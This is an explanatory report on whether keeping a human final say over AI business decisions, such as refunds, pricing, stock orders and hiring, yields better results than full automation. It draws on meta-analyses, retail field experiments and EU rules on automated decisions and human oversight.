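# Does keeping humans in charge of final decisions give companies better results than fully autonomous AI?

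## What does a human final say mean, and what would count as a better outcome?

Many companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that employees once made alone, such as how to price a product, how much stock to order, whom to lend to, whom to interview, and how to answer a customer who wants a refund. Some of these systems are statistical models that use records of past cases to make predictions. Others are language models, which can read a complaint and write the reply. With either kind, the company can let the AI's output take effect directly, or it can give the final say on each case to an employee, who may approve the output or do something else.

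Managers and regulators usually describe a human final say as keeping a "human in the loop", and they tend to defend it on several grounds. It may make decisions more accurate or profitable, make customers and staff more willing to accept them, and give the company someone who has to answer for them. One of these claims can be true when another is false. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that bank customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it, even though the advice was no better than the AI's own.

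### Four ways to handle a refund request

For example, an online shoe shop might accept returns for thirty days, and after that only if the shoes were faulty. Five weeks after delivery, a customer writes that the sole of a 100-euro pair has split, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. Without AI, an employee reads the message, looks at the photograph and decides whether to grant it.

Under a *human final say*, AI recommends or drafts, and a person decides whether to accept, change or reject the result. Suppose the shop's model classes the split as ordinary wear and recommends refusing to pay, but the employee remembers three other complaints about the same batch and pays. This is an *override*, in which the person decides differently from what the AI recommended.

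A *supervised agent* is an AI that acts by itself while a person watches and can take over some cases. For example, the software answers customers and moves the money, while an employee follows twenty conversations on a screen and takes over the one where the customer mentions a lawyer.

*Full automation* means that the AI's decision takes effect without a person approving the individual case. For example, an AI might refuse a refund seconds after a customer complains, without anyone looking at the photograph the customer sent. People still write the refund policy, and someone may audit a sample of cases at the end of the month.

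*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the shop example, the prediction is the chance that the shoes were faulty, the recommendation is "refuse", the decision settles the matter, and the execution is the message or the payment. An employee with the final say makes the decision in every case, while an employee who supervises an agent makes it only in the cases they catch in time.

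In practice, the line between these arrangements is unclear, mostly because being "free to accept, change or reject" a recommendation is a matter of degree. An employee who must clear 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each. If the manager also requires a written reason every time someone departs from the recommendation, the employee can still override it but has little real say. The company formally gives humans the final say, but its results will probably be much like those of full automation, with the added cost of wages.

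The *co-pilot model* is the view that companies should use AI to assist employees, who still make the decisions, rather than to replace them. It is broader than a human final say, which is an arrangement for one kind of decision. A shop owner can believe in the co-pilot model and still automate every refund below 20 euros.

### What a study has to compare

To find out whether the employee should make the final decision, a researcher can measure how well the human and the AI each do alone and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments that reported all three measurements and distinguishes two results that are easy to confuse. *Augmentation* means that the human with AI does better than the human alone, while *synergy* means that the human with AI does better than either alone.

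One experiment in their review shows how much the two can differ. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Per 1,000 hotel reviews, giving humans the final say produced 140 more correct answers than people without AI and 40 fewer than the AI alone.

The same researchers used the same design to test people and an AI on pictures of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. The combination showed synergy, and removing the person from this task would have meant 170 fewer correct answers per 1,000.

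Augmentation was present in both tasks, so a company cannot use it to work out which of the two situations it is in. Augmentation shows only that employees perform better with the tool than without it. To find out whether the tool would perform better without the employees, a study needs an *AI-only arm*, a group of cases that the AI decides alone. A shop that gives its service staff an AI assistant and compares this year's errors with last year's has measured augmentation at best, however large the improvement.

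Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation, the weaker comparison, is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the AI alone is not an option there. They are right, but on this measure the study only supports giving AI to people who would have to decide anyway. It doesn't show whether the rule requiring them to decide improves decisions.

Synergy means only that the person and the AI together do better than either alone on whatever the study measured, usually accuracy. It doesn't account for the cost of the person's time or for other ways to divide the work. If the employee's good overrides are all on damaged-goods claims, for example, the shop might do better to send only those claims to a person and automate the rest.

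### Counting what the reviewer adds

A simple sum puts these pieces together. Compared with full automation by the same AI,

value of the final say = F·g − S·l − N·c + A

F is the number of AI errors the person fixes, and g is the average gain from fixing one. S is the number of correct AI decisions the person spoils, and l is the average loss from spoiling one. N is the number of cases the person reviews, and c is the cost of each review. A is the value of any change in acceptance from having a person decide, and it can be negative.

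Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests, each with a yes or no answer, and the AI gets 900 right. An employee reviews them all and changes 60 of the AI's decisions. Because there are only two possible answers, each change either fixes an error or introduces one. If 36 changes fix errors and 24 introduce them, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 912, or 91.2%. If 24 fix errors and 36 introduce them, it falls to 888, or 88.8%. The employee overrides the AI equally often in both cases, so the number of overrides alone is not enough to tell whether the review improved accuracy.

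Each review takes ten minutes of an employee who costs 24 euros an hour, so a review costs 4 euros and the shop spends 4,000 euros in total. In the good case, that buys 12 extra correct decisions at about 333 euros each. This is a poor bargain on 100-euro shoes unless a wrong decision costs the shop far more than the price of the shoes.

Wrongly refusing a refund may lose the shop a customer for good, while wrongly paying one costs the shop only that refund. The table shows some invented combinations, in euros per 1,000 requests, with A left at zero.

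| Situation | F | S | g | l | Review cost | Value of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fixes than spoils, equal stakes | 36 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | −2,800 |
| More spoils than fixes, equal stakes | 24 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | −5,200 |
| More fixes than spoils, fixes worth more | 36 | 24 | 400 | 100 | 4,000 | +8,000 |
| More spoils than fixes, fixes worth more | 24 | 36 | 400 | 100 | 4,000 | +2,000 |
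| Employee sees only the 200 most doubtful requests | 36 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 800 | +400 |

In the fourth row, the employee lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.8% but makes the shop 2,000 euros richer, because the fixes keep valuable customers and the spoils only give away shoes. Studies of the same employee could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they measure accuracy or profit. The last row has the same overrides as the first, but assumes, optimistically, that all 60 fall among the requests where the model's confidence is lowest. Cutting the number of reviews is then enough to turn a loss into a small gain.

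Many business decisions have more than two possible answers. Suppose the best price for a pair of shoes is 47 euros. If the AI proposes 49 and the manager changes it to 46, the manager has improved the price but still not found the best one. For prices and stock orders, it therefore makes more sense to add up the money gained and lost across all overrides than to count how many fixed or spoiled a decision. Overrides help overall if the gains exceed the losses, just as they do when fixes outnumber spoiled decisions in a simple count.

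Fixes and spoils are hard to count from real records. Employees will talk about the good customers they rescued, but they often never find out that they spoiled a correct decision. The shop also sees only the outcome of the decision it made, so if an employee pays a claim that the AI would have refused, nobody may ever learn whether the claim was honest. The shop can still measure the reviewer's net effect by randomly assigning requests either to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer and comparing the results, even if nobody can label each override as a fix or a spoil.

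The groups have to be large, though. If an employee's overrides were no better than coin tosses, 60 of them would still split 36 to 24 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 15% of the time. So an improvement of 1.2 percentage points over a thousand cases would not be convincing evidence that the employee has any skill.

### Where fixes and spoils come from

A person can beat a good model's recommendation mainly by having *private information*, relevant facts that the model lacks, such as the employee's memory of the faulty batch. Lenders use the term *soft information* for the kind that isn't recorded as data, like a loan officer's impression of how a shopkeeper runs the business. Private information is an advantage only until the model has it too. Once the shop records complaints by batch and feeds them to the model, the employee's memory adds nothing in this case.

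Two habits make reviewers less effective. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It keeps F low because the reviewer approves the AI's errors along with everything else, while the company still pays N·c for the review. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative, which raises S. Yang and colleagues collect several explanations for this aversion from earlier research: people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, they trust it less when a task seems subjective or the stakes are high, and experts may feel that it threatens their authority.

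If a company tells staff to trust the AI more, they will override fewer of its correct decisions but also catch fewer of its errors. Telling them to trust it less has the opposite effect. The final say becomes more valuable when staff override the AI more often where it is wrong and less often where it is right. Training, incentives or a better screen might achieve that, but a company would have to test whether they do.

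The last term, A, needs care because researchers often measure it through *advice-taking*, which is how far a person's final choice follows the advice given, whether or not the advice is right. If customers follow advice more closely because a banker stands behind it, they benefit when the advice is good and are harmed when it is bad. A can also be negative because of delay. The shoe shop's customers may prefer a refusal in ten seconds to a refusal tomorrow morning. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that customers might take a human's involvement for a sales tactic, or suspect that it only adds noise to a sound calculation.

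### Why companies keep a person in charge

Firms' reasons for keeping a human final say are accuracy, acceptance, answerability and the law. The accuracy argument is usually that people have private information, or that a model built on past data may miss a change that is rare or absent in that data. A shoe shop's switch to a new supplier is one such change. Acceptance can be part of the product. The investment firm Vanguard sells AI-based advice with access to human experts, and Yang and colleagues contrast it with a competitor, Wealthfront, whose service is fully automated. Answerability means that an identifiable person can explain a refusal and take the blame if it was wrong.

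Answerability and the law do not fit neatly into the sum, because they work more like conditions that a company accepts before it starts to calculate. The sum can still show what meeting such a condition costs. In the first row of the table, a shop that keeps its reviewer only so that someone can answer for refusals pays 2,800 euros per 1,000 requests, or 2.80 euros a request. Some managers would call that cheap, but they should not describe it as an investment in accuracy, even though accuracy did go up a little.

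### What EU law requires

Two European Union provisions come up often in this debate, and both require less than people often assume. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a mortgage might well meet that threshold, but refusing a refund on a pair of shoes rarely would.

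GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* also sets out three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards apply in each case, and for contracts and consent they include the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* likewise lists human intervention among the possible safeguards. So a lender that relies on consent can let its model refuse an application without human review, provided the applicant can reach a person afterwards. This review on request costs much less than a human final say, because N shrinks to the number of people who complain.

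Article 22 has applied since May 2018 and is still in force in the EU, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*; the United Kingdom has replaced its own version. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on a reform of the GDPR on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament would begin only once the Parliament had its own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original reform proposal would have weakened Article 22. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped that part, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights group EDRi.

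Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias.

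A person can have the power to override an AI system without approving every case. Article 14 of the AI Act requires separate confirmation by at least two people for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, with some exceptions. For other high-risk systems, a well-designed supervised agent could in principle satisfy the article. However, the article does not guarantee that oversight works. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal paper, criticises the Act for leaving automation bias mainly to providers, when the bias also stems from design and from the setting where people use the system.

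As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any company. It was due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Annex III includes employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, so the 2027 date applies to hiring and lending. A private employer whose high-risk hiring software is on the market before December 2027 may stay outside the rule for longer, because the Act applies to such systems only if their design changes significantly after that date.

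## What do experiments show when humans, AI and the two together do the same task?

Researchers have compared people, AI and the two together on the same task many times, mostly in laboratory and online experiments rather than in companies. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose 2024 review supplied the hotel-review and bird examples above, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. They then pooled the results in a meta-analysis, which combines many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

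### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

The experiments measured different things, such as the share of correct answers, the size of errors or the quality of a piece of work. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average.

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

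J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of the difference in small samples. If employees get 74% of refund requests right with AI and 70% without it, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g is about 0.4. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The 106 experiments yielded 370 of these effect sizes. In the table, a positive number means people with AI did better than the comparison.

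| People with AI compared with | Tasks | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same | AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same | People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

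In a decision task, participants choose from fixed options, such as granting or refusing a refund. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks is positive but could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these numbers almost entirely reflect what happens when humans have the final say. When the AI was better alone, results with a human final say were about half a standard deviation worse than with full automation. When people were better alone, a human final say beat full automation by more than the table shows, because the table compares it with unaided people, who did better than the AI.

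The overall average of −0.23 depends on which tasks researchers chose. If they had picked more tasks that people do well, the average would have been higher and might have been positive. A company therefore learns more from finding out whether its staff or its AI performs better alone than from the average.

### Why skilled people might override better

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to override the AI. The hotel review and bird tasks illustrate this well because they had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%), but people's own ability differed. People working alone were much less accurate than the AI on the reviews, and giving them the final say lowered accuracy below the AI's own. On the birds, where they were better than the AI, their final say raised accuracy above the AI's.

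This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it because the experiments didn't randomly assign skill at the task. People may do well alone because they notice things the AI misses, and the same information would improve their overrides. A simpler reason also helps explain why giving people the final say does worse than AI alone when the AI is good. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

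### How far the 2024 results still apply

The meta-analysis mostly covers older AI, because its experiments ended just as chatbots were spreading. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks and only about 10% from open-ended creation tasks. Many participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They usually know nothing about a case beyond what is on the screen, so these experiments probably understate what an experienced employee could add.

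The measurements also left out the cost of reviewing, and counting it would make a human final say look worse against full automation. But a simple accuracy score treats every error alike, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth having if they catch rare but very expensive mistakes.

Results varied widely. The review attributed about 98% of the variation in synergy to something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular company's results. Tests also suggested that studies showing people improving with AI were more likely to be published, which may have inflated the +0.64, but they found no such problem for synergy. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. The article recommends randomised experiments comparing people, AI and the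 combination.

In October 2026 the same researchers repeated their review for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, with little human involvement. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. As in that review, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

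These results don't show that synergy has become rarer. The gap looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, the models it covers are probably well behind those companies can buy today.

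Only 54 of the 451 experiments included an AI-only condition, so the synergy figure comes only from those. The update found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had only three experiments in which the researchers divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

### Can people learn when to override?

A reviewer who never finds out which overrides were right has little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants usually had very little opportunity to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback.

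Synergy averaged +0.12 in the studies with feedback and −0.17 in those without. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its output. With both explanations and feedback, synergy averaged +0.30, with a plausible range of −0.18 to +0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it averaged −0.31, and the whole plausible range was negative.

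Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help only when people can check them against what turned out to be true. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and this feedback would expose the error. But only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback. No study randomly gave feedback to only some participants, so studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result still pointed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the study characteristics in the original review.

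In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they received informative signals about it. They then overturn fewer of its correct decisions, but someone who learns to agree with the AI every time only gets the same results as full automation at a higher cost. To do better, people have to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. That is hard in a shop or a bank, where staff often never find out whether it was right to refuse a refund or reject a loan.

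### Designing advice around what people already know

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tried to improve the AI's advice rather than the person reviewing it. In their online experiment, 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants and could earn a two-dollar bonus for a correct one. Participants saw which role each applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E, while the algorithm used only the personality type.

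Participants also knew that every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Someone who made perfect use of the role alone would have been right 76% of the time, as would the best possible algorithm with only the personality type.

Participants without advice were right 69.5% of the time. Those who got recommendations from the algorithm that was most accurate on its own were right 76.2% of the time, practically the same as full automation. A third group got recommendations that McLaughlin and Spiess had designed to complement what people knew, and was right 81.6% of the time.

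The two algorithms disagreed about only one personality type. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so the standard algorithm recommended hiring all five. But two of the good applicants were engineers, whom participants already knew to be good, and only one of the three non-engineers was good. The complementary algorithm therefore recommended rejecting type E, on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway.

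Followed blindly, the complementary algorithm would have been right only 72% of the time. Its advantage was that people overrode it in the right places. The published figures allow a rough count per 1,000 decisions:

| Advice | Correct if followed blindly | Overrides | Fixes | Spoils | Correct with a human final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 760 | 197 | about 100 | about 98 | 762 |
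| Complementary | 720 | 256 | 176 | 80 | 816 |

A company that chooses its AI by testing it alone could therefore choose the worse adviser. However, McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what their participants knew, and a company rarely knows this about its reviewers. A real employer would also give the algorithm the role each person had applied for, and an algorithm with both facts could have made these decisions without human help. The method is more promising where the reviewer's knowledge is hard to record.

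The benefits also depend on the reviewer understanding the advice. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked. The benefits were stronger among those who answered every question correctly, while the estimates for the rest were mostly too noisy to show a benefit.

### Experiments with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that gave an early sign that access to a strong model isn't enough to improve diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

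More recent work suggests this is partly because AI assistance can make people less likely to notice the AI's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 online raters to judge 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they were often wrong on different items. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%.

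Raters' accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%, when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Out of every 1,000 items, Sonnet alone got 347 wrong. Raters got 127 of those right without help, but only about 71 when they saw its suggestions. On the items Sonnet got right, seeing the suggestions reduced raters' mistakes from 155 to about 107. The suggestions therefore moved raters towards Sonnet's answers whether or not those answers were correct, which is consistent with automation bias.

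Raters given a different kind of help, built on Google's Gemini, scored 64.5%, two points above the unaided raters and about one point above Gemini alone. But among the items Gemini got wrong, the share that raters got right fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these are not causal estimates. On some items the models could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting raters, so worse advice may explain part of the loss.

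*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven medical studies. In three, experts and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI did better than experts working without it, and experts working with it corrected too few of its mistakes for the combination to beat the AI alone.

But some teams beat their AI, even when the people were much worse at the task. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone got slightly more than a third of answers right, while teams of people and AI got 81.7%. Choosing the best AI on the team for each question, with perfect hindsight, would have given only about 75%. This is some evidence against the theory that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging the AI's answers. Perhaps such people can recognise a good answer, or build one from the AI's suggestions,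 even if they couldn't produce it on their own.

The kind of support people receive also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI alone was right 60% of the time. Of the kinds of support participants received, only explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy above 60%. With these explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones.

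*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary business decision. In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered products over many periods. Unsold stock cost money, and unmet demand meant lost sales. A conventional ordering formula always supplied a recommendation. In one version, participants also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning before they chose the order.

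On a standardised profit scale, people with only the formula scored 0.466, and the language model using the formula scored 0.482 with no human involved. People who had the final say over the model's recommendation scored 0.534, about 10% more than the model alone. They tended to depart from its recommendation after sudden jumps in demand. They also ordered more when earlier shipments had failed to arrive, which the model sometimes did not account for.

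An average like this can be misleading, though. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the group could outscore both the model and the average unaided player without anyone having gained from the combination. Baek and colleagues therefore worked out the smallest share of players who must have done better with the model than they could have done with either alternative:

share who gained ≥ the largest value, over all scores t, of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

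F_a(t) is the share of people who would score t or less using the better of their two alternatives, which are playing without the model and leaving every decision to it. F_b(t) is the share who score t or less when they see the model's recommendation and have the final say. For example, if 80% would score 0.5 or less using their better alternative, but only 20% score that low with the final say, then at least 60% must score higher with the final say. In the actual results, the minimum share who scored higher was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product.

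This is good evidence that giving humans the final say can beat full automation, but it comes from three products and volunteers in a classroom. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product. For the product on which the AI did particularly well, the estimate was slightly negative, though that could be due to chance.

People can improve results without reviewing every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with an online fact-checking task. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people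 the prediction added a negligible amount.

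## Do managers who can override pricing and stocking algorithms raise profits?

Some retailers have measured how managers' overrides affect profits by ignoring a random share of the overrides and letting the algorithm's decisions take effect. This allowed them to compare overrides with AI-only decisions using real products and real money. On average, overrides lowered profits in one of these experiments, raised them in another and made no clear difference in a third. The software relied mainly on sales records, and the results date from 2020 to 2025, so a retailer could probably buy better software today.

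### Which car parts to keep in stock

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a chain that sells replacement car parts. Its software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. Merchants, who manage the chain's product range, could keep a flagged product on the shelf, and they overrode about half of the software's decisions.

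For each of 4,397 products, the chain followed the software in a random 15% of the stores where the software had flagged the product, and followed the merchant in the other 85%. This compares the same product in different stores, so the merchants' choice of which products to keep could not distort the result.

Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. Chen, Hu and Li (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* that products at the growth stage have little sales history for an algorithm to use. For example, a part for a recent car model may sell slowly because few of those cars are old enough to need repairs. Its past sales make it look like a failure, but a merchant may know how many of the cars are on the road. For a ten-year-old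 part, the sales record already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

Per product per store, merchants gained more on growing products than they lost on older ones, but they lost money overall because they kept so many more of the older ones. The chain could probably have had the gain without the loss by allowing overrides only on growing products.

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) later tested another kind of override at a car-parts chain and got the opposite result. Merchants could change the sales forecast, and the algorithm then calculated stock levels from the changed forecast. For comparison, the chain ran the algorithm on some products with no human changes, so this experiment also had an AI-only arm. They found that the merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

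The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and a small share of the products produced most of the profit gain. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by how much gross margin each had earned the year before. The top tenth accounted for 66% of the total gain and the top fifth for 97%. Among products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, the merchants' changes seemed to reduce profits slightly. If the chain had let merchants adjust only the top 30% of products, the total gain would have been slightly larger and the merchants would have saved most of their time.

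Merchants again had the most room to improve on the software with new products. Their changes cut the forecast's mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) by about 60% for the 521 growing products, but hardly changed it for the other 16,955.

At least two differences between the experiments could explain why overrides lost money in the first and made money in the second. The first experiment covered only products that the software had already flagged as poor sellers, so every override meant keeping one of them. In the second, merchants supplied a fact about demand and left the calculation to the algorithm, which may suit people better than making the whole decision. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override, so these explanations are guesses.

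### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set most of its prices. Each week the software forecasts how many units of a product would sell in a given country at 15 levels of discount. It then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% that should maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one type of clothing, can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one. The algorithm's price stands unless a manager steps in, so the system is closer to a supervised agent than to a human final say. In a study of the system, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), managers' discounts covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

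In two experiments, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products, which left the algorithm's price in force. The first experiment ran for 15 days in 12 countries and covered about 33,000 products, and the managers did not know that their discounts were being blocked. To limit the risk, the company included only the half of the managers' discounts that its software rated worst. The software rated each discount by comparing the profit margin it predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price.

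The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered around 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of how the managers' discounts were rated. The table shows the results for the products whose discounts Zalando blocked.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-rated half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13%, could be chance |
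| Second experiment: worse-rated half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11%, could be chance |
| Second experiment: better-rated half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks because Huelden and colleagues measured it against a small baseline. With the managers' discounts, these products earned little, since one of the two quality groups was losing money. In the second experiment, blocking the same kind of discount, the worse-rated half, produced a gain of only 11%, which could have been chance. So the first experiment is good evidence that some overrides were harmful, but a poor guide to how much a company would gain by stopping them.

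The most useful result, in the last row, is that profit fell by about a third on products where Zalando blocked the managers' better-rated discounts. Full automation would have lost this profit, while accepting every override would have allowed discounts that probably lost money. Zalando can do better than either by using the software's rating to decide which overrides to accept. The rating already existed for other purposes, so Zalando would not need a new model.

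Managers were at an obvious disadvantage because they gave each product the same discount in every country. If a winter boot sells well in Sweden and badly in Italy, the algorithm can cut the price only in Italy, while the manager cuts it in both. Prices varied more between countries after Zalando blocked the managers' discounts. The average category contains about 39,000 products, so a manager could hardly price each product separately for each country by hand.

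The managers' advantage was their knowledge of fashion. They follow trends in one type of clothing closely and may notice a change in taste before it shows in the sales figures. Huelden and colleagues suggest that some overrides also paid off because managers can exceed Zalando's limits on how far the algorithm can move a price in a week. Those limits prevent a bad forecast from causing a disaster, but an exception may be justified when a manager wants a deep discount and the software also predicts that it would be profitable.

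If this explanation is right, the managers helped partly by undoing limits that other people had put on the algorithm. A company could test this by loosening those limits for a random set of products without involving the managers. Zalando's experiments did not include such a group.

The experiments also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show what happened to the clothes left in the warehouse. Fashion retailers discount partly to clear stock before the season ends, and the products in the table sold far fewer units when managers' discounts were blocked. Leaving out what happened to the unsold stock could make blocking look better than it was.

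### A model that copies the salesperson

Pricing between businesses is harder to automate because salespeople often negotiate with clients they have known for years. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals retailer whose salespeople price each order separately. A salesperson who hears on the phone that an order is urgent may charge more.

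The researchers fitted a separate model to each salesperson's past prices, using recorded facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the client. Each model learned what its salesperson usually charged in such a case, not which prices had been profitable, so it could repeat the salesperson's systematic mistakes along with their expertise.

The experiment ran for eight working days and covered more than 2,000 quotes. Salespeople entered their own price first. On about half of the quotes, chosen at random, they then saw the price their model would have charged, and could switch to it, move towards it or ignore it. Profit per item on these quotes was $10.95 (11%) higher. The recommendations moved salespeople towards the model's prices, which changed how often clients accepted.

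People can profit from advice based only on their own habits, probably because they are inconsistent. Suppose a salesperson's usual margin of 20% is about right for a certain kind of order, but they charge 15% after a bad morning and 25% after a good one. The low price gives away money and the high one loses some clients, whereas a model of the salesperson's habits would give 20% every time.

This field experiment had no AI-only arm because the retailer was unwilling to let the model set prices alone. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer instead simulated full automation, using an estimate of how clients would have responded to different prices. They calculated that the model would have earned 4.9% more than the salespeople did without it. They also simulated a hybrid in which a second model sent each quote to either the salesperson or the pricing model, whichever was predicted to earn more. The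 hybrid would have earned 7.8% more than the salespeople.

The 11% comes from clients who accepted or rejected real quotes, and the 4.9% from a calculation of what clients might have done, so the difference between them doesn't show that a human final say beats full automation by six points. The field result shows the effect of salespeople working with the model, but whether they did better than the model alone remains unknown.

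The hybrid also didn't give salespeople the final say on every quote, since they priced some and never saw the rest. The best policy in the fact-checking experiment similarly automated the cases in which the AI was confident. Salespeople got the more complex quotes, which had more items or metal that needed processing. An earlier version of the work, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* (Karlinsky Shichor, 2018), found that human judgement was best for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. In such cases the model has few similar orders to learn from, and the salesperson may learn something useful by talking to the client.

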